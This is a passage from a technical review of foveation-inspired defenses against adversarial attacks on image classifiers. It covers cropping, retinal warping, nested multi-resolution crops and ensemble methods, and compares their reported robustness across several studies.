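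Their other hypothesis concerns the crop. Call the crop T, the perturbation δ and the network's local weights w. Since cropping and resizing are linear, the score after the crop splits into two parts:

$$f(T(x+\delta)) \approx w^\top T(x) + w^\top T(\delta)$$

The left-hand part is the object's score, which should hardly drop, because the network tolerates changes in an object's position and size. Luo and colleagues proposed that the network doesn't tolerate the same changes in the perturbation, which looks nothing like an object. The attacker matched δ to the weights pixel by pixel, so δ no longer matches them once it is shifted and enlarged.

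On images the network classified correctly, they found that the crop changed the object's own score much less than it changed the perturbation's effect on that score. The hypothesis therefore holds for the perturbations they tested, which came from attacks on the uncropped image. An attacker who knows the crop would optimize δ against the network and the crop together, and nothing in the hypothesis implies that this would be hard.

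### The results on ImageNet

Luo and colleagues tested three well-known networks of the time, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. They attacked the networks with L-BFGS, an optimization method that they set up to find a perturbation with a small L1 norm, and with the single-step sign attack. In the main experiment, they scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that pushed the right label out of the top five.

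The paper tests several ways of cropping the image. The object crop uses the dataset's hand-drawn box around the object. For the saliency crops, a model that predicts where people look picks three regions, and the classifier averages its scores over them. The table shows top-5 accuracy under the L-BFGS attack.

| Network | Clean image | Attacked | Attacked, then object crop | Attacked, then saliency crops |
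|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

Recovery from the sign attack was less complete, with 72.1 percent for AlexNet and 68.6 percent for VGG after the object crop.

Some of the gain is unrelated to the attack, because cropping also removes distracting background. The object crop raised AlexNet's accuracy on clean images from 78.4 to 81.9 percent, a small effect compared with the recovery from 0.5 to 78.0 percent. The object crop also requires a human to locate the object first, so the saliency crops better indicate what a working system could do.

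A bigger problem is the size of the perturbations. Suppose the right label's score is m above the score it has to beat. The smallest successful perturbation reduces that lead by just over m. If a fraction r of this effect survives the crop, the label keeps a lead of about (1 − r)m, so removing even 10 percent of the effect can restore the right answer. If the perturbation is three times the minimum, the crop has to remove more than two thirds of its effect.

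Real attackers have no reason to stop at the minimum perturbation when they can use the whole budget. Luo and colleagues also tested perturbations of the same size for every image. At an average change of 5.3 gray levels out of 255, AlexNet's accuracy was 11.7 percent without a crop, 54.0 percent with the object crop and 49.9 percent with the saliency crops. The gain of about 40 points is large, but accuracy stayed well below the 78.4 percent on clean images, and the attacker still knew nothing about the crop.

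They also reported how much larger a perturbation had to be to fool the network after the crop. For the object crop, the paper's table gives a factor of 5 to 6 for the sign attack and 14 to 26 for L-BFGS, though its text gives about 5 for L-BFGS. These factors overstate the protection because they leave out every image that the network got wrong after the crop. They also appear to come from enlarging the original perturbation, and a new one computed for the crop could be much smaller.

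### Attacking one crop and testing another

Luo and colleagues considered an attacker who anticipates the crop, and claimed that the defense survives. They cropped each image to the object's box and computed the attack on the cropped image. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 81.9 to 1.8 percent, so a network given a crop is about as easy to fool as one given the whole image. They then moved the crop a little, so that about 12 percent of it was background, and accuracy rose to 76.8 percent. When they instead pasted the attacked object back into the full image, accuracy was 75.1 percent.

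From this they argued that the defender can always switch to a crop the attacker didn't use. They saw this as an advantage over adversarial training, since a developer can easily choose a new crop during a test but can't retrain a network.

The argument assumes that the attacker commits to one crop before the defender picks another. A white-box attacker would know all the crops the classifier might use and could look for one perturbation that works on all of them. Luo and colleagues drew their shifted crops from a set of only ten, five positions and their mirror images, so an attacker could have computed the average gradient over the full set exactly. They didn't run that attack, so 76.8 percent is the accuracy against an attacker who targeted a different crop from the one the defender used.

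Perturbations larger than the minimum often fooled the network even on crops that the attacker had not targeted. At the same 5.3 gray levels, the L-BFGS attack on the object crop reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 10.4 percent on that crop and 33.0 percent on a randomly shifted one. Averaging over all ten shifted crops raised accuracy only to 36.3 percent.

The saliency crops have a similar gap, because an attacker could target both the classifier and the saliency model. Luo and colleagues observed that the saliency maps were robust to the perturbations, and explained that the attacks were meant to disrupt object recognition, not the prediction of where people look. The saliency model used the same kinds of network as the classifier, so it probably had the same weaknesses.

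In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) noted that foveation had yet to prove effective against more powerful attacks. Shah and colleagues objected in 2023 that the crop came after the attack, so the attack didn't account for it. They compared this to obfuscating the gradients and called any reported gains suspect. They also doubted that the method resembles the eye, since it discards the periphery instead of blurring it.

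The objection about timing is fair for the main experiment but a little too broad for the one with shifted crops, where the attack did include a crop, though not the one used in the test. The comparison with obfuscated gradients is also imprecise, because cropping and linear resizing have gradients that the attacks could have used but didn't.

### One image that fools the network from many views

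OpenAI's blog post *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) gave more evidence that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. It showed a picture of a cat that the Inception v3 network classified as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 undid the attack. But the post also presented images that kept fooling the network at many scales and angles.

An early version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* cited Luo and colleagues among those who had argued that simple transformations undo adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues agreed that this was true of examples made in the usual way, but used a method called expectation over transformation to show that it is not true when the attacker accounts for the transformations while making the example.

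Their comparison of three attacks shows why Luo and colleagues' test was too easy. The goal was to make Inception v3 label a tabby cat as an oil filter at every zoom from 1x to 5x, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and changes allowed only inside the box around the cat:

- Plain PGD produced an image that worked at 1x and failed at other zooms.
- An attack on five fixed zooms, 1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x, worked at those five and failed in between.
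- An attack that drew new random zooms at each step worked across the whole range.

Luo and colleagues had tested the equivalent of the first attack. The second shows that knowing a few of the possible crops isn't enough when the defender can pick from a continuous range, which supports their point that a new crop can defeat an attack made for old ones. The third removes the defender's advantage because the attacker has prepared for every zoom in the range.

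The main experiment, with its 96.4 percent success rate, covered 1,000 images. Each view resized the picture by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees and moved it anywhere within the frame. Luo and colleagues' ten crops each discard about 21 percent of the image's area, which is equivalent to a zoom of about 1.13 and a small shift. Apart from the mirror images, these changes are well within the range that the attack handled.

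Three-dimensional objects were harder to attack. The attacker could change only the texture of 200 simulated objects, and the average success rate was 83.4 percent over random rotations, camera distances and backgrounds. A 3D-printed baseball designed to be labeled an espresso was labeled that way in 59 of 100 photographs, fewer than the printed turtle. The misses are of little help to a defender, because in most of them the network still misidentified the baseball, often as "coffee" or "bakery."

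These experiments didn't attack Luo and colleagues' classifier. The perturbation budget for the cat image was also 0.05, or about 13 gray levels, more than twice the 5.3 in Luo and colleagues' fixed-size test. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if the budget is too small or the range of transformations is too wide. A defense based on random crops provided a test of whether a perturbation that works on every crop would be too large to be practical.

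### Averaging over random crops

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of altering an image before classifying it. One, which closely resembles the foveation defense, takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Each crop covers 16 percent of the image. Unlike Luo and colleagues' object crop, this method doesn't require knowing where the object is.

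The attacker in these tests knew the network's architecture and weights but did not know about the defense. Under four attacks, the averaged crops classified 40 to 60 percent of images correctly, while the network, a ResNet-50, could reach at most 76 percent on clean images. Guo and colleagues concluded, much as Luo and colleagues had, that adversarial examples are sensitive to changes in the position and scale of the perturbation. They added that the network had trained on randomly cropped and rescaled images, which may partly explain why cropping beat the other transformations in this test.

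The cropping defense also did better than adversarial training under an iterated version of the sign attack, keeping 43.9 percent top-1 accuracy compared with 5.1 percent for a network trained on adversarial examples from several models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favored cropping because the attacker didn't know about the transformation. They argued that a strong defense should be random and have no usable gradient, but random cropping does have a usable gradient.

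Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke all five transformations within months. Expectation over transformation was enough to break cropping and rescaling, while the other four required BPDA. The three report results only for the strongest defense. Its accuracy fell to 0 percent, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

They did this at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, a perturbation whose L2 norm was 1 percent of the image's own. This is a typical change of a little over one gray level per pixel value, about a quarter of the size in Luo and colleagues' fixed-size test. The network was different, and 30 random crops are not the same as a few well-chosen ones, so the numbers don't transfer exactly. But they make it unlikely that covering many crops forces the attacker to make large changes.

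## Sampling more densely at the fixation point: retinal warping

Retinal warping samples the scene densely near the fixation point and sparsely farther out, so it keeps more of the scene in view than a crop does. It places the samples on an ordinary square grid, which a standard classifier can process. In the warped image, the area around the fixation point looks enlarged and everything else looks squeezed toward the edges.

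The warp used in the main robustness tests comes from neuroscience. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo wrote it for *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), which used computer-generated images to control the activity of neurons in the primate visual cortex. Reddy and colleagues adapted the code for their 2020 robustness study, noting that this kind of sampling made standard networks better at predicting how such neurons respond. Some later papers cite the 2020 study as Vuyyuru and colleagues, because the published version gives the lead author's full name, Manish Reddy Vuyyuru.

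### How the warp works

The program starts from the output. For each pixel of the warped image, it works out which point of the original to read:

1. It measures where the pixel lies relative to the fixation point and converts this to polar coordinates, a distance r′ and an angle θ.
2. It replaces r′ with a new distance r = g(r′) and leaves the angle alone.
3. It converts r and θ back to a horizontal and a vertical position in the original image.
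4. It copies the color at that position. The position usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate or take the nearest one.

The radial function g determines what the warp magnifies. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tuned theirs to mimic the way cone density falls with eccentricity, which Reddy and colleagues describe as exponential. For any chosen density, we can find the function by counting samples. Let D(s) be the number of samples per original pixel at distance s from the fixation point. The output has one sample per pixel, so a disc of radius r′ in the output holds πr′² samples. They all have to come from the disc of radius r in the original:

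$$\pi r'^2 = \int_0^r D(s)\,2\pi s\,ds \quad\Rightarrow\quad r' = \sqrt{2\int_0^r D(s)\,s\,ds}$$

Solving this for r gives g.

The effect is easy to calculate with a simpler formula from the documentation of fovi, a software package for foveated vision. It sets the magnification at distance r from the fixation point to 1/(r + a), which has the same form as Horton and Hoyt's formula for V1. A smaller a gives stronger foveation. The package arranges its samples differently from the 2019 warp, but we can use the formula for how much a warp stretches the image along the radius. If we fixate on the center of a 320 by 320 image, set a to 10 pixels and scale the result so that the left and right edges stay in place, a point r pixels from the center moves to r′ = 56.5 ln(1 + r/10).

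| Distance from the center, original (pixels) | Distance after the warp | Stretch along the radius | Stretch around the center | Samples per original pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 10 | 39 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 40 | 91 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 80 | 124 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The output has no more pixels than the original, so sampling the center more densely means sampling the edge less densely. Half of the warped disc comes from the central 16 percent of the original one. Near the edge, the samples are three pixels apart along the radius, so the warp either loses stripes narrower than that or turns them into false coarse patterns. It also distorts shapes, making a small square near the edge three times as long in the direction around the center as along the radius.

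The warp can't add detail at the center. It spreads each central pixel over about 32 output pixels, so the area looks smooth. The fovea collects finer detail than the rest of the retina, but the center of a warped image is sharper only relative to the image's own edges.

### The retinal fixations model

In their retinal fixations model, Reddy and colleagues placed the warp in front of an ordinary ResNet and trained the network from scratch on warped images. They used a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, with images cropped to their central 320 by 320 pixels, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. During training, the fixation point is random, up to 80 pixels from the center in each direction for ImageNet. In testing, the model averages the logits from the same five fixation points every time, the center and four points 80 pixels away from it both horizontally and vertically.

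Averaging over several views improves accuracy even without a warp. Reddy and colleagues therefore used both a plain ResNet and a "coarse fixations" model, which averages over five 224 by 224 crops, as baselines. The table shows accuracy on clean images.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 10 classes | ImageNet, 100 classes | ImageNet, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 88.1% | 89.4% | 76.8% | 59.5% |
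| Coarse fixations | 87.7% | 91.2% | 78.4% | 61.3% |
| Retinal fixations | 88.9% | 90.2% | 78.2% | 62.9% |

On full ImageNet, the warped model beat the plain ResNet by 3.4 points. The crops gave about half of that gain. More importantly, the warp didn't reduce clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually does.

Warping the image slows a network slightly, but using several fixation points slows it much more. Shah and colleagues later timed both on one graphics card. A plain ResNet classified 370 images per second and a warped one 314. With five fixation points chosen separately for each image, the warped network classified only 26 per second, partly because the software could no longer warp a whole batch at once.

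### Accuracy under attack

The most detailed robustness figures for the warp come from the ten hand-picked ImageNet classes. They are in the appendix of Reddy et al., which compares five-step PGD with a single-step attack of the same total size.

| L-infinity budget | Single step | Five-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.005 | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.02 | 54.0% | 23.6% |
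| 0.05 | 37.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 24.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are more generous than ordinary robust accuracy. If the model classified the clean image correctly, the attack succeeded only if it pushed the right class out of the model's top three, and there were just ten classes. Reddy and colleagues also ran attacks with the usual criterion, under which any wrong answer counts, and the warp's advantage over the baselines was smaller. The test set has only 500 images (ImageNet's 50 validation images for each class), so a figure near 60 percent has a standard error of about two points.

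Across all the attacks Reddy and colleagues tried, the gain over the better baseline ranged from zero to about 30 points at budgets up to 0.02, and it disappeared at larger budgets. They speculated that the gain ends roughly where people start to notice the changes. If so, uneven sampling might help explain why small perturbations don't fool people, while a separate mechanism, something like an anomaly detector, catches the large ones.

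The paper's own visual inspection doesn't fit this well. In its example, a picture of a shark, the changes seemed to become visible at a perturbation budget of about 0.2 or 0.5. The warped model's accuracy was already down to 1.4 percent at 0.05, so by this estimate it failed on perturbations that a person wouldn't see.

On CIFAR-10, a network that another group had adversarially trained kept 82.1 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.005, 76.6 percent at 0.01 and 31.3 percent at 0.05, where the warped model was close to zero. The comparison is a little unfair to the warped model, because the other network was much larger and had trained on the same kind of attack. The warped model came closest on confident mistakes, in which the right class drops out of the top three. At 0.005 it made nearly as few of these as the adversarially trained network.

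### What the uneven sampling contributed

The warp skips some pixels, enlarges others and does both unevenly, and any of these could have produced the gain. Looking at several parts of the image isn't enough to explain the gain, because the warped model was consistently more robust than the coarse fixations model. Reddy and colleagues then built a "uniform resampling" model, which enlarges the same crops evenly. At a budget of 0.01, it did worse than the better baseline. They concluded that uneven sampling was the main cause of the gain.

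That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. Enlarging a 224-pixel crop to 320 pixels stretches it by a factor of about 1.4, probably much less than the warp stretches the center. The experiment therefore doesn't separate uneven sampling from strong magnification. It also doesn't rule out that the warp works as data augmentation. The warp bends the same object differently each time it appears in training, so the network may learn to ignore the fine patterns that keep changing.

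Reddy and colleagues make a similar guess, that uneven sampling teaches the network to rely on larger features, which are harder to attack. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, tested a similar idea on several networks modeled on the visual system, including the warped one. They removed fine detail from the images and measured how accuracy recovered as they put it back. The brain-inspired networks gained most from detail of medium fineness, while the ordinary networks gained more from the finest detail. Adversarially trained networks did best on very coarse images. These results support the guess and also suggest that the warp moves a network only part of the way toward the features that adversarial training favors.

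### Checks for gradient masking

In almost all of their attacks, Reddy and colleagues used exact gradients, computed through the warp and averaged over the five fixed test points.

Their best evidence comes from varying the number of attack steps. Five-step PGD lowered accuracy at least as much as a single step at every budget. In the published version, they also ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, each a twentieth of the budget, and accuracy fell only slightly further.

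The black-box results support the same conclusion. Perturbations computed on a plain ResNet with a budget of 0.005 left the warped model with 93.3 percent accuracy, while a direct attack reduced it to 56.1 percent. The 56.1 percent isn't comparable with the 84.0 percent above, because this attack targeted one particular wrong class and used a different selection of images. The gap also shows that the warp, like Luo and colleagues' crops, can look much stronger when the attacker ignores it.

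Some of the other checks carry little weight:

- They ran the boundary attack, a black-box method that uses only the model's decisions, for 1,000 iterations on one picture of a panda. Its perturbation was over a hundred times larger than PGD's, but this may only mean that 1,000 iterations were too few.
- They tried BPDA on two pictures, with the identity in place of the warp. It failed at small budgets, but the identity is a poor substitute for a warp even when the real gradients are sound.
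- They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works and has no fixed budget. A well-tuned version should fool any undefended network on nearly every image. This one left the plain ResNet with 69.2 percent accuracy and the warped model with 81.0 percent, so it was too weak to say much about either.

Reddy and colleagues tested random fixation points only once. The model picked five points at random for each test, and the attacker averaged the gradient over five random samples at each of five steps. Each attack therefore used only 25 gradient computations, while Gao and colleagues needed 200 against random resizing, so we can't tell from this run whether random fixation adds protection.

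### Why the gain was largest under L-infinity

Reddy and colleagues' foveated models gained most under L-infinity attacks and least under L1, the reverse of what averaging pixels would produce. The warp is also unlikely to average pixels, since it copies them near the fixation point and skips them near the edge.

The order is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they used the same budgets, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, for all three norms. These can't be ordinary L2 budgets. An L2 norm of 0.02 spread over the 307,200 values of a 320 by 320 color image would change each value by less than a hundredth of a gray level, which is too little to do any damage. The attack software probably measured L2 perturbations as the root mean square change per pixel value and L1 perturbations as the mean absolute change.

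If so, the three attackers did not have equal freedom. A perturbation's mean absolute change is at most its root mean square change, which is at most its largest change. With the same numerical budget, an L2 attacker can therefore make every perturbation an L-infinity attacker can, and others besides, and an L1 attacker can make still more. The warp would then have helped most against the most restricted attacker, L-infinity, just as it helped most at the smallest budgets.

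The geometry of the warp may also contribute, since an L1 or L2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation budget on the pixels that the warp magnifies. Averaging over five fixation points limits this, because a pixel that one view magnifies covers much less area in the others.

### Later tests

Machiraju and colleagues attacked the warped model again in 2022, along with three other brain-inspired networks. One adds feedback connections, another learns to match recordings from mouse visual cortex, and the third has a simulated V1 as its first stage. They tested the warp on CIFAR-10 with APGD at budgets of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8 gray levels and compared each network with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of its base architecture.

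At the two small budgets, the brain-inspired networks did about as well as the adversarially trained ones, in some cases better, and lost little clean accuracy. At 4 and 8 gray levels, the adversarially trained networks were clearly ahead. This agrees with Reddy and colleagues' finding of a gain only for small perturbations.

Machiraju and colleagues also tested the warp on 15 kinds of common corruption, such as noise, fog and blur. The warped model averaged 75.5 percent accuracy, compared with 66.9 percent for its baseline and 75.4 percent for a network adversarially trained at 4 gray levels. Most of the gain came from blur and loss of resolution. Accuracy rose from 70.3 to 87.8 percent on zoom blur and from 67.0 to 86.0 percent on pixelated images, but it fell slightly on fog and brightness changes. The gains on blur make sense because enlarging the center of a 32 by 32 image blurs it,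 so the network trains on blurry input.

In 2023, Shah and colleagues ran the hardest test. They took Reddy and colleagues' published code, renamed the method R-Warp and retrained it on 224×224-pixel images from ImageNet and Ecoset. They chose five fixation points for each test image using DeepGaze-III, a model that predicts where people look, and attacked with 25 steps of APGD.

Their paper gives an overall accuracy under white-box attack, which appears to average over three L-infinity and three L2 budgets. At each budget, it gives the warp's accuracy only as a difference from that of their own blurring method, R-Blur. The warp's figures in the three budget columns below therefore come from subtraction and may be off by a percentage point. RandAffine is a baseline that rotates, shifts and shears the image in five ways and averages the logits.

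| Network | Clean | Budget 0.002 | Budget 0.004 | Budget 0.008 | White-box average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, plain ResNet | 70.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, RandAffine | 68.3% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, warp | 67.7% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Ecoset, plain ResNet | 71.2% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Ecoset, RandAffine | 67.6% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Ecoset, warp | 71.1% | 17% | 2% | 0% | 4.5% |

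The warp only slightly outperformed the plain network and was barely ahead of RandAffine, which is not modeled on the eye. On ImageNet in particular, averaging over five slightly different views explains almost all of the gain. An adversarially trained network averaged 43.5 percent on ImageNet and 47.5 percent on Ecoset under the same attacks.

If anything, the test favored the warp, because Shah and colleagues chose the fixation points on the clean images and kept them there throughout the attack, so the attacker couldn't move the model's gaze. The warp's advantage also disappeared on common corruptions, with 32.5 percent for the warp and 33.6 percent for the plain ResNet on ImageNet, and 40.0 and 39.4 percent on Ecoset. All of the networks had trained on heavily augmented images, which may have given the plain one much of the robustness that the warp would have added.

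### Why the results are so far apart

In 2020, the warped model scored 84 percent at a budget of 0.005. In 2023, it scored about 2 percent on Ecoset and roughly zero on ImageNet at a smaller budget of 0.004.

| Test of the warp | Classes | Attack | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 10 | 5-step PGD | the right class leaves the top three |
| Machiraju and colleagues | 10 | APGD | the top answer is wrong |
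| Shah and colleagues | 565 and 1,000 | 25-step APGD | the top answer is wrong |

The perturbation budget can't explain the gap, since the better result came at the larger budget. The number of attack steps probably explains little of it, because Reddy and colleagues' results hardly changed when they ran 1,000 steps.

The number of classes matters more. Shah and colleagues' plain ResNet kept 27 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.002 on ten Ecoset classes and 3 percent on all 565. Class count doesn't account for everything, though, because the ten-class network fell to 2 percent at 0.004.

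In Reddy and colleagues' study, the warp gained at most about 30 points over the better undefended baseline, so where the warped model scored 84 percent, that baseline must have scored at least about 54. An undefended network with ten classes therefore kept more than half its accuracy in one study and almost none in the other, at nearly the same budget. Most of the gap between 84 and 2 percent must come from how the two groups measured robustness, not from the warp.

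The top-three criterion is the most likely reason, since pushing the right answer below three others takes a much larger change than pushing it below one. Differences in the choice of classes, the training and the attack's loss function may also contribute. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run APGD with the ordinary criterion on Reddy and colleagues' ten-class models.

Shah and colleagues' test of this warp seems to be the most recent one published. A stronger attack could hardly lower accuracy further on ImageNet or Ecoset, where it is already close to zero under attack. Combining the warp with adversarial training, which none of the three papers tried, would be more useful. The warp lowers clean accuracy only slightly and already nudges networks toward coarser features, so it might reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. It might also add nothing once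 the network has learned to ignore fine patterns.

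## Several resolutions centred on one point

A classifier can take several crops of a scene around the same fixation point, from narrow and sharp to wide and coarse, and process each one separately. This keeps the levels of detail apart, whereas a warp combines them in one distorted image. The approach is modelled on V1, which has a range of receptive-field sizes at each eccentricity.

### Why the cortex might keep several sizes

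Poggio, Mutch and Isik (2014), in *Computational role of eccentricity dependent cortical magnification*, proposed a reason for this arrangement, assuming that the main task of the brain's object-recognition pathway is to respond to an object in the same way when it moves or changes size. Their argument is about recognizing things at different distances and does not address adversarial examples.

When you look at the middle of an object and walk toward it until it appears twice as large, a detail of width s at distance x from the fixation point becomes 2s wide and moves to 2x. If a receptive field of size s at x responded to the detail before, a field of size 2s at 2x has to respond to it now. Suppose the smallest receptive fields cover a small central window, and every field that the larger views require is added. The fields of each size then cover a window whose width is proportional to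 that size. On a graph with distance from the fixation point on the horizontal axis and receptive-field size on the vertical axis, the set forms an upside-down pyramid with its tip cut off.

Every window holds the same number of receptive fields, because the wider windows contain larger ones. Poggio and colleagues estimated this number from earlier measurements. The smallest fields in V1 are about 1.33 arcminutes across (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), and the minimum size grows by roughly 0.1 degrees per degree of eccentricity. The finest fields therefore extend to an eccentricity of 1.33/0.1, or about 13 arcminutes, and about 40 of them, half-overlapping, span a window 26 arcminutes wide. The same number of the largest central fields, which are 21 arcminutes across, spans a window of about 6 degrees.

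These figures are rough. Growth rates in the monkey data ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, which would make the finest window between 17 and 53 arcminutes wide, and Poggio and colleagues say their estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A classic eye chart still supports the general pattern. Its letters grow with distance from the center, and a letter that is just readable remains just readable when the whole chart is enlarged.

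The arrangement tolerates changes of size better than changes of position, since fine detail is available only near the fixation point. Poggio and colleagues think this tradeoff is sensible because an eye movement can correct for position, while correcting for size requires moving the whole body. They propose that people recognize things by combining several fixations, each contributing a fragment of the image at a range of resolutions.

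A simple way to implement foveation is to crop several nested windows around a fixation point, each about twice as wide as the last, and shrink the larger ones to the size of the smallest.

### The cortical fixations model

Reddy, Poggio and colleagues built such a classifier alongside their warped one and called it the cortical fixations model. From a 320 by 320 ImageNet picture it takes square crops 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, then blurs and reduces each to 40 by 40. The smallest crop keeps every pixel, while each value in the largest stands for about 36 pixels. The four crops together hold 6,400 pixels, about 6 percent as many as the original picture. For CIFAR-10 the model takes only two crops, 15 and 30 pixels wide, both stored at 15 by 15.

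Each crop goes through its own branch of a ResNet. The branches have few enough filters that all four together need about as much computation as one standard network. A final layer predicts the class from the branches' combined output. Because the network might learn to rely on only one branch, training included an extra penalty, called an auxiliary loss, that makes each branch predict the label on its own. In testing, the model averages over five fixed fixation points, as the warped one does, but the outer four are only 40 pixels from the center in each direction.

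This model is less accurate on clean images than the warped model. It scored 56.3 percent on full ImageNet, compared with 59.5 percent for the plain ResNet and 62.9 percent for the warped model. It also scored about 3 points below the plain ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on a hundred ImageNet classes, and just under 1 point below it on ten classes.

Under attack on the ten classes, it held up somewhat better than the warp at the larger budgets:

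| L-infinity budget | Nested crops, single step | Nested crops, five-step PGD | Warp, five-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 63.6% | 34.4% | 23.6% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 32.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The 34.4 percent figure uses the same generous top-three rule as the warp's figures. Neither model was consistently ahead. For example, under a targeted attack at a budget of 0.005, the crops kept 54.9 percent and the warp kept 56.1 percent.

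The last row suggests that the attack on the crops was a little weak. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture plain gray, yet five of the 500 test images were still classified correctly. Five steps were probably too few to use such a large budget fully. With a hundred classes, the same budget did reduce accuracy to zero.

### What produced the gain

The model combines blurring, shrinking and a branched network, so Reddy and colleagues tested simpler models that each kept some of these parts. They ran the tests on the ten classes at a perturbation budget of 0.01.

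- Splitting a network into branches without giving them different resolutions made robustness worse or left it unchanged.
- Blurring ordinary crops with a Gaussian filter helped a little.
- Using only the widest crop, shrunk to 40 by 40, helped more, but less than the full model.

They concluded from this that part of the gain comes from relying on large-scale features, and the rest from combining several resolutions. They suspected that the branches see different enough versions of the image to make different mistakes.

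Under the linear analysis, shrinking might help because the effect of an L-infinity budget tends to grow with the number of inputs, and a 40 by 40 color image has 4,800 values while the full picture has 307,200. Using several resolutions might also help, because pixels near the fixation point feed all four crops and the attacker has to fool every branch with one perturbation. Fine patterns mostly vanish in the coarse branches, while a broad shift reaches all of them. If fooling different branches requires different changes to the same pixel, the attacker has to split the budget. However, Tan and colleagues found that a single perturbation at 8/255 carried a separate attack for each scale, which suggests that splitting the budget hinders the attacker little once it is that large.

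How the model combines its branches also affects its robustness. Reddy and colleagues made their model more robust than the one in their main results by taking the average or the maximum across branches, or by randomly dropping 75 percent of the combined features during training. Training on images cropped to the object's bounding box didn't help, though cropping also left far fewer training images.

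Reddy and colleagues also combined the two mechanisms by taking the nested crops from the warped image. The result beat the baselines but was no more robust than the better of the two mechanisms alone, and sometimes less. If the warp and the crops protected a network in different ways, we would expect some extra gain from combining them. The lack of one fits the simpler idea that both push the network toward coarser features. However, they called the combination naive, and cropping a warped image magnifies its center twice.

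### A stack of resolutions with random shifts

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported much larger gains at a much larger budget, 8/255. Their defense shrinks the whole 32 by 32 image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across instead of cropping it. It then enlarges each copy back to 32 and stacks the copies with the original, which turns 3 color channels into 12, and a network classifies the stack in one pass. Every copy covers the full image, so there is no fixation point and the method isn't strictly foveation.

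The inspiration still came from the eye, this time from microsaccades, the tiny involuntary movements it makes while it fixates. They range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes. At its sharpest point the eye resolves about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest microsaccade moves the image by at least one "pixel." These movements are usually thought to keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan guessed that they also make vision more robust, because the brain judges a stream of slightly different views instead of a single frame.

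To imitate this, they shift each copy at random by up to 3 pixels, add noise, and slightly alter its contrast and color. The noise is strong. Its strength is given as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 26 or 51 gray levels, while the attacker may change a pixel by only 8. The method resembles the eye only loosely, because the network receives all its views at once and the eye receives them one after another.

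The second half of the defense uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier, known as a linear probe, on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152. When they attacked the network's final output to make it classify a dog as a car, only the probes on the last few layers were fooled, and most of the others still classified the image as a dog. Attacks on an early layer likewise had little effect on the late ones. As in Luo and colleagues' test of shifted crops, the attacker targeted one part of the system and the defender used another to classify the image, so the experiment doesn't show whether one perturbation could fool all the layers at once.

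Averaging the probes' logits would let an attacker win by fooling one of them very strongly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore devised CrossMax, a rule with three steps:

1. Subtract from each probe's scores that probe's highest score.
2. Subtract from each class's scores the highest score that any probe now gives that class.
3. For each class, keep only the third-highest of the remaining scores, or the median when combining separate networks of similar quality.

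The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A small invented case with three probes, using the median, shows the effect. The picture is of a dog, and the attacker has pushed probe 3 hard toward "cat":

| | Dog | Cat | Dog, after subtracting | Cat, after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Probe 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Probe 3 | 2 | 20 | −18 | 0 |
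| Average | 3 | 7.3 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

The average picks the cat, and CrossMax picks the dog.

### The reported results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random parts. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks that includes APGD. The table shows their results for a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. Their adversarial training was light, with a single-step attack and only a few passes through the data.

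| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of resolutions | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
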